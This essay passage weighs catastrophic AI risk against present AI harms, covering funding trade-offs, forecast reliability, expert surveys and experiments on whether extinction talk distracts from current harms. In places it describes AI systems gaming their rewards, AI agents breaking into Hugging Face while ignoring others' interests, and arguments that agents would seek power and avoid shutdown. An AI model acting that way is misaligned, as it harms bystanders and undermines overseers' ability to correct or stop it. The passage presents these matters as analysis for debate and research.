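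For example, suppose a budget of 100 is split between a programme against catastrophic risk, which does 3 × ln(x) units of good when it receives *x*, and a programme against present harms, which does ln(y) units when it receives *y*. Logarithms rise steeply at first and then flatten out, so each programme does less good with each additional unit of money. One more unit does roughly 3/x units of good in the first programme and 1/y in the second.

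| Split (catastrophe / present harms) | Value of the next unit for catastrophe | Value of the next unit for present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 95 / 5 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The best split gives 75% of the money to catastrophic risk and 25% to present harms, matching the three-to-one ratio of their stakes. If the split were 50/50, moving money towards catastrophic risk would do more good, while if catastrophic risk received 95%, moving some to present harms would.

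The example can also mislead in the other direction, because with weights of 1,000 to 1 the same rule would leave present harms with a tenth of one unit. The logarithm also guarantees that neither programme ever drops to zero, because it makes the first dollar almost infinitely valuable. In Jones's formula the first dollar buys only a limited reduction in risk, which is why the best amount to spend is so often zero. Nobody has measured how the benefit of either kind of work actually changes with spending.

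Where an individual donor should give depends partly on what others already fund, so the donor shouldn't just copy the ideal split. If 90% of the money already goes to catastrophic risks and 10% to present harms, someone who thinks catastrophic risks deserve three times as much funding as present harms should still give the next dollar to present harms.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

All these calculations need a probability, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no available estimate is worth using. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, considers three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

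One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no similar cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in judging whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Another way is to reason from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

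That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament that encouraged participants to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among *superforecasters*, people with training and a strong record in predicting events such as elections and wars, the median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the estimates of a fairly worried expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100, and that few participants changed their estimates.

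A good record on other questions is limited evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe, because someone could greatly exaggerate such risks for a whole career and still score very well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it accurately, but the other never gives an answer below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, ten thousand times too high. A judge using a common scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with 95% confidence.

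Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk.

That last belief is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Aryeh Englander argued in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He added that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. In a reply titled *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy.

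Price gives what is probably the best general answer, which is that risk managers constantly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and they can't avoid it when doing nothing is one of the options. A government that turns down the $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's package is acting as if the money would lower the risk by less than 1 in 65,000, even if no official has estimated the reduction.

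However, another reader of the essay raised a problem that Price doesn't resolve. Policymakers need to estimate what a particular measure would change. For climate change, economists can compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Even with good estimates of the total risk, there would be almost no evidence for premise 2 of the expected-value argument, that the work would lower that risk.

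### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have a thought experiment about what happens when people always choose the option with the highest expected value. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a huge number of lives in return. You think the chance that this is true is one in a quadrillion (15 zeros). The stranger then promises to save a quintillion lives (18 zeros). The expected benefit is 1,000 lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you lower your estimate of the probability, the stranger can promise to save more lives.

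Arguments about the far future can have the same form. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes an estimate that Bostrom called conservative, that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of a percentage point is worth 100,000 lives, and almost any project on existential risk could claim a reduction that small. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint, comparing this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

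Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in principle but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. That is true of the total risk, but the effect of one contribution may well be tiny. If a $10 billion effort lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, each $1,000 donated lowers it, on average, by 1 in 100 billion.

Small shares of this kind are common in ordinary life, though, and people don't usually call voting a Pascal's mugging. A voter has almost no chance of deciding a national election, but voters together do decide it, so it makes sense to judge their joint effort. The effort in the example changes the risk by 1 in 10,000, more than many safety regulations change anyone's chance of dying.

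A simpler answer to Pascal's mugging is to count only people who exist. The stakes can then never exceed about eight billion lives, and a chance below 1 in 8 billion of saving everyone is worth less than saving one life. The mugging is therefore a serious problem for arguments that rest on astronomical numbers of future people, but a much smaller one for the arguments of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley.

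### Victims who have a claim

Expected value counts every life saved equally, whoever is saved and whatever threatened them. Many people think this misses something. A mining company will often spend far more to rescue one trapped miner than it would have spent to prevent the accident, and most people would be appalled if it didn't. The miner is a particular person who will die without help, while no one can identify the people who would be saved by a programme that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. There is also a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the programme saves no one.

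Some present harms are also injustices, which is a separate reason to address them. When police arrest an innocent man because of a false face-recognition match, he has a claim against them, regardless of how many other people the money could have helped if spent differently. A court that refused to hear his case because pandemic vaccines were a better investment would have misunderstood its job. Supporters of AI ethics can say the same about a lender whose model penalises people in certain postcodes. The lender owes those customers fair treatment, even if other work would do more good for humanity as a whole.

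The reply about identity is fairly convincing. People who die in a catastrophe are as real as the miner, and the only reason nobody can name them is that nobody knows yet whether it will happen. Schubert and colleagues also found that ordinary people care about extinction largely for the sake of its immediate victims, so most don't need a theory about future generations to want to prevent it. They asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Of those who ranked the outcomes in that order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from 0% to 80%. The figure rose to 77% when the researchers described a wonderful future that humanity would lose.

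The point about injustice is harder to answer, and perhaps nobody should try to answer it with a calculation. It establishes that police forces, lenders and AI companies must stop wronging people and compensate those they have wronged, whatever else society spends money on. Those who did the wrong should bear most of the cost. But this doesn't settle how a government or charity should spend money that it doesn't owe to anyone in particular. Future risks can also give rise to claims of justice. If a company exposes billions of people to even a small chance of death without their consent, for its own profit, they have a complaint against it before anything goes wrong.

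### Weak arguments for a high probability

Someone can accept expected value and still think that the case for an AI catastrophe is poor. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version of the case by Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
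3. It will be much harder to build agents with the goals people want than agents with bad goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the agents with bad goals will seek power over humans.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the six claims. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 12% chance (0.7⁶). If each had a 30% chance, the conclusion would have about a 0.07% chance. Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10%.

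Thorstad concentrates on the claims about bad goals and power-seeking. He argues that even if Bostrom is right that power is useful for almost any goal, it doesn't follow that an agent would do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if AI agents care so little about everything else that they would permanently disempower humanity to gain power.

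The usual evidence comes from systems that found loopholes in their instructions. Designers rewarded one system for leaving few *visibly* dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening the chests they unlocked. Thorstad notes that these were very simple programs and language models understand what people mean far better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

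This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to an ethical question may not match its behavior during a long and frustrating task. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents ignored other people's interests to reach a goal, a danger that Thorstad underrates, but they were not trying to rule humanity, which is the kind of example he asks for.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) looked for a mathematical proof by studying an agent that can either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can move between several states. Suppose that the room has three states, that the agent can stay in any of them, and that each of the four states, including shutdown, is equally likely to carry the highest reward. Entering the room is then the best choice in three cases out of four. Their theorems generalise this result to show that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, it is better to keep more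 options open, and so to avoid being shut down.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a very large set of harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland, and developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. He adds that a real agent acts on the values it has, so how it would behave if somebody shuffled them is irrelevant.

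These are good objections to the proof. They show that nobody has established that capable AI agents will seek catastrophic amounts of power, but they don't show that the agents won't. Suppose a reader who gave each of Carlsmith's six claims a probability of 70% responds to the objections by cutting the claim about power-seeking to 7%. The overall probability falls from about 12% to 1.2%, which is still slightly above the risk in Jones's baseline. Thorstad's arguments also leave out catastrophes that people cause on purpose, for example by using AI to design a virus, which don't require an AI system to seek power.

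### How low the bar should be

Price concludes from this kind of uncertainty that who has to prove what should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A hospital emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price argues that if experts warn of a disaster on the largest scale, people who want to dismiss the warning need to be extremely sure they are right.

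Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights.

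Even someone who rejects all the surveys and all of Carlsmith's claims would struggle to show that the risk is below one in ten million. This is a very strong argument for studying the problem, since study takes few resources and a false alarm would waste only a few researchers' time.

It is a much weaker argument for drastic action. Postponing the *Challenger* launch would have done little harm, whereas stopping AI development for decades over a false alarm might mean that some people die of diseases AI could have helped to cure. Here Narayanan and Kapoor are right that whoever proposes the drastic measure has to justify it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence a measure needs depends on how much would be lost if the danger is not real. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe is plenty to justify a research grant, but not obviously enough to justify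 a ban.

### What the expert surveys asked

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher set off a panic online in September 2026. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction and often put them at 10%, 20% or more. News coverage that spring had suggested that only 3% of AI researchers worried about extinction at all. Both kinds of figure come from real surveys, but the surveys asked different questions.

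| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | What is the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| University College London, 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% of answers named existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | What is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100? | Median expert: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

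The 5% figure comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 of whom received this wording of the question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Half of them answered 5% or less, and a minority with very high estimates raised the mean. The question has no deadline, and it combines extinction with a loss of power that people might survive, so multiplying 5% by eight billion does not give a valid estimate of expected deaths.

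The 3% figure reached the public through *Nature*. Intelligibberish's web article *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) attributes it to Elizabeth Gibney's report in the journal on 21 April, which covered the University College London survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is the original source. The team emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered the open question. The responses were collected in June and July 2024, nearly two years before the *Nature* report.

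People can worry most about one thing and still take another seriously. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might well name fraud or unemployment as their biggest worry, because those seem almost certain. The answers were also spread across many topics. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers, while bias accounted for 4.5% and privacy for 4.0%. If the survey showed that experts don't care about extinction, it would show nearly the same about bias and privacy, two of the central concerns of AI ethics. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, a problem that many AI safety researchers think could lead to extinction. Some answers counted in more than one category, so those about extinction or about alignment and control make up at most 7.4% of the total.

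O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They have a point, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting how society will cope with it. Shulman and Thornley also note that in an earlier survey of the same kind, small changes in wording produced implausibly large changes in the answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven objects that the scenarios were too vague. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it's important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the question should be included in at least one survey.

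The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10% from 241 language models asked the same question. Their answers varied far less than those of human experts, but the models learned from what people have written about the subject, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

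The newest forecasts estimate the risk separately for different rates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% if by then AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about how fast AI capabilities will improve, which people can measure each year.

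The same survey asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster said 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has less force here, because within a decade people will start to see which forecasts of this kind were right and whose judgement about AI disasters deserves some trust.

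## Does talk of catastrophe distract the public from present harms?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development because they feared for humanity's safety, and critics responded much as *Nature*'s editors had in 2023. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the episode to a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had set off that month's panic online. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Hubinger's post got 37 million views, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that the estimate was "not unreasonable".

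On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Berkowitz also reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

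Two days later, the columnist Natasha Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. On the same day, Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cited the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's view that such claims can create a smokescreen, intentionally or not. Ball wanted urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes.

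Other critics were more concerned with money. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), written in reply to Coxon and Hubinger before Amodei's call, argues that a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. According to Marcus, investors hear that a technology could end the world and conclude that it must be worth billions. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) and *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) make the same charge. The September warnings did not have that effect at once, as AI share prices had fallen in the preceding days, according to Lennard. That doesn't refute Marcus, whose claim covers ten years and is mostly about venture capital.

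Ball also complains about how blame is assigned. Journalists wrote that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed OpenAI's poor security, pointing out that its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet.

None of this requires the executives to be lying. Ball and Marcus both think many people in the industry believe what they say, and Lennard leaves the question open. But the distraction hypothesis concerns only attention, and warnings could cause harm without distracting anyone. If they attract investors, companies may release more products and do more harm while the public worries about deepfakes as much as ever. People can also pay close attention to a break-in and still blame the software for a decision that managers made.

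### The argument step by step

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues set out the distraction argument formally. One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023, so the team is not entirely disinterested. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
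   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
   - It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

It follows that talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

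Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than fear is, since it gave investors a reason to spend and other people a reason to worry. Fear and investment would then rise together even if neither caused the other. The same problem affects Marcus's claim that investors respond to each new warning. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract anyone, because companies could spend some of it on fixing current problems.

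Executives were already prominent in the debate before extinction became a common topic. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British news, in which nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products by playing down the risks. The part about self-regulation fits the September episode poorly. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that the executives asked for oversight backed by governments, though what they ask for in public may differ from what their lobbyists ask for.

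In reply to the claim about framing, Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steered discussion towards future risks. They noted that Google's chief executive had called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and withdrawn the feature, and that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. Their reply is less convincing now, because it has been clear since September 2026 that companies do sometimes put future risks at the centre of public discussion. They accept that this could distract people if companies talked only about systems that don't exist yet and explicitly played down current harms. That condition seems too strict, because a company can draw attention away from a subject by never mentioning it, and the one-sentence statement of 2023 did not mention present harms. Swoboda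 and colleagues are more convincing on motive, arguing that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation.

Their evidence on legislation comes from 2023 and 2024. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. Even if all four effects are real, that doesn't explain why attention to one harm must reduce attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues think some trade-offs are likely. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend months cleaning training data, work that someone worried about extinction might consider useless. But this disagreement is about how developers should spend their time, and is little evidence of what the public notices.

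Critics could repair the premise by explaining how the distraction happens. People have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about what deserves it. When famous scientists and executives all discuss extinction, journalists cover it, and readers hear less about wrongful arrests. This version of the argument doesn't depend on claims about investment or self-regulation, and researchers can test it.

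### Three experiments with news headlines

The most direct test comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not quietly change them to fit the results.

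| | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Each participant was in one of four groups. The first read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, the third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

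Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked about *capability*, meaning how likely people thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They later suspected that this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (will it happen within ten years?) and *impact* (how significant would it be if it did?). They used all three measures in Study 3.

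The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the studies, so some differences will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
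| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As intended, headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing it, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate risks. In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and rated the immediate risks as more likely.

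One result in Study 2 fits the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about threats to humanity gave lower ratings, by 0.42 points, to how much bias, misinformation and similar harms would matter if they happened. Correction raised the p-value from below 0.01 to 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but this does not prove that there was no effect.

Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to check such results, and the rating rose by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The p-value implies that the true effect in that study probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. But Study 3 included no British participants, so an effect specific to Britain is still possible. If the two results are equally good evidence, the best estimate is their average, a fall of about 0.16 points. An effect that small would hardly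 justify the accusations of September 2026.

### What five headlines cannot show

In the experiment, people in the existential-risk group read five more headlines than the control group, and these didn't replace any others. A newspaper's front page has room for only a few stories, so a story about extinction may take the place of one about a wrongful arrest. The experiment can show whether fear of extinction makes people care less about harms they already know about, but not what happens when they never hear about a harm because a story about extinction took its place.

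Five headlines are also a brief exposure, and a longer one can have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after one talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. People who attend a talk on AI risk are unusually interested in it, and the main findings don't cover concern about present harms. But if one evening can change estimates that much, months of alarming news might have effects that a short survey misses.

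The ratings also don't show which risks people would choose to act on, and the distraction hypothesis is partly about that choice. Someone can rate every risk 9 out of 10 and still have time to write to a politician about only one. Hoes and Gilardi did record whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI and how they ranked different risks, but their published test of the hypothesis relies on the three ratings.

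Finally, the participants were ordinary members of the public, but editors, legislators and foundations make many of the decisions that matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

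Emma Hoes was more cautious in the university's announcement than in the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems, according to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

### A finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber and others have argued that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so that when they become more anxious about one danger they become less anxious about others. This idea is older than the dispute about AI. A study of farmers in Argentina seemed to support it, finding that as the farmers became more concerned about the climate, they became less concerned about politics.

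The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test, because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about at the same time. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change, though their concern should have collapsed if the pool of worry were finite.

Sisco and colleagues (2023) then tested worry and attention separately. People who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if people had a finite pool of worry. But when people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less attention to climate change. Both results make sense because people can worry about several things at once but have limited time to read about them.

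This distinction helps explain why both sides of the AI dispute are confident. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry and found no consistent decline. Lennard and Ball are mostly talking about attention, and the climate research gives them some support. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic and the climate are separate subjects, while deepfakes and rogue agents are both AI topics. An editor who decides to cover AI more heavily might run more stories about both.

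### Evidence from the first wave of warnings

Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that Grunewald gathered in late 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. Grunewald worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the safety side. The analysis covered policy, internet searches, Twitter followers, funding and a comparison with environmentalism.

The policy evidence was mixed. Biden's executive order gave plenty of space to present harms, but three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald thought this was natural for an international meeting, since countries can deal with many present harms on their own. Leading AI ethics groups were still receiving large grants. Their best-known advocates were gaining followers at least as quickly as before, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily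 Bender gained many around the time the warnings became news.

Grunewald estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, people and organisations, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

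These estimates are valid only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald conceded that something probably did. ChatGPT had just increased interest in almost every question about AI. Attention to AI ethics could have grown in 2023 but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction, and follower counts can't show whether this happened. The evidence does rule out the strongest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which talk of existential risk drives other concerns out of public discussion.

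Grunewald thought the argument over distraction was a poor substitute for a debate about the size of the risks. Someone who is sure that AI can't cause extinction will see any time spent on the subject as a distraction, like official planning for the end of the world predicted by a Mayan calendar, but someone who thinks the chance is 10% will find that description strange.

### What the news has covered

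If talk of extinction were crowding out present harms, it should make up much of the news about AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found 16,312 English-language articles that described at least one negative effect of AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in several categories.

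| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13% of the articles, almost twice as many as existential risk, and economic harms appeared in about 25%. Only the environmental harms that Lennard mentions received clearly less coverage than existential risk. Existential risk was a minor theme even though the period includes all of 2023, when the open letter and the extinction statement made headlines. It was a little more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

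The figures are approximate. The language model GPT-4o sorted the articles, and when the researchers checked a sample, they found about 15% of the items in a plainly wrong category. That error rate matters a great deal for a category that makes up only 7% of the total. The researchers also had to leave out articles behind paywalls, and they counted a brief mention as much as a front-page story.

The same team's study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), shows how much such findings depend on the categories used. About a fifth of the American articles in the study covered "system safety, failures and limitations", a category that includes both catastrophic risks and chatbots with weak safeguards. Left-leaning outlets emphasised weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. "Discrimination" is just as broad.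 Right-leaning American outlets covered it more than any others (36% of their articles), often because they thought chatbots were biased against conservatives. The rarest category in all six countries was harm from the way people use AI, such as over-reliance. Coverage of extinction can hardly explain that neglect, since jobs, fraud and discrimination took up far more space.

Both studies end almost two years before September 2026, and front pages may have changed a lot by then. More recent figures cover AI as a whole. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. Around 10% of all stories mentioned AI, compared with about 2% for climate change, and only about 0.05% mentioned both. If AI news is displacing other news, the displaced stories could be about subjects unrelated to AI.

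Present harms also compete with one another for media coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares of coverage grow while others' shrink. Because the shares add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall even when the number of articles about it does not. A campaigner who sees privacy's share fall might blame talk of extinction when the cause is a surge of stories about deepfakes.

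### Which warnings move people

The best test of what makes people act suggests that bias and lost jobs move them more than extinction does, though the critics assume that extinction is the more gripping subject. Ball may still be right that claims of doom or utopia will always attract more clicks than modest ones.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for example by adding their name to a petition or getting in touch with a politician. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling. Unlike rating scales, these repeated choices force people to set priorities.

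Messages about jobs did best, and those about children did most consistently. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, find it hard to imagine exponential growth, and respond less to dangers unconnected to their own lives.

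They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout the years of open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports linked suicides to conversations with chatbots. So a present harm did more to interest people in regulation than the warnings about extinction did.

The test compared messages with one another, so it can't show whether hearing about extinction makes someone care less about jobs. A message that ranks last can still persuade many people. The survey also took place in October 2025, eleven months before Hubinger's post reached 37 million views. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI policy.

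Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously and want laws to help prevent it, but they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. If others follow this advice, people who worry about catastrophe will draw public attention to present harms. Supporters of AI ethics might welcome the help, or they might suspect that the campaigners are using the victims of these harms for another purpose.

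### Whether one fear feeds another

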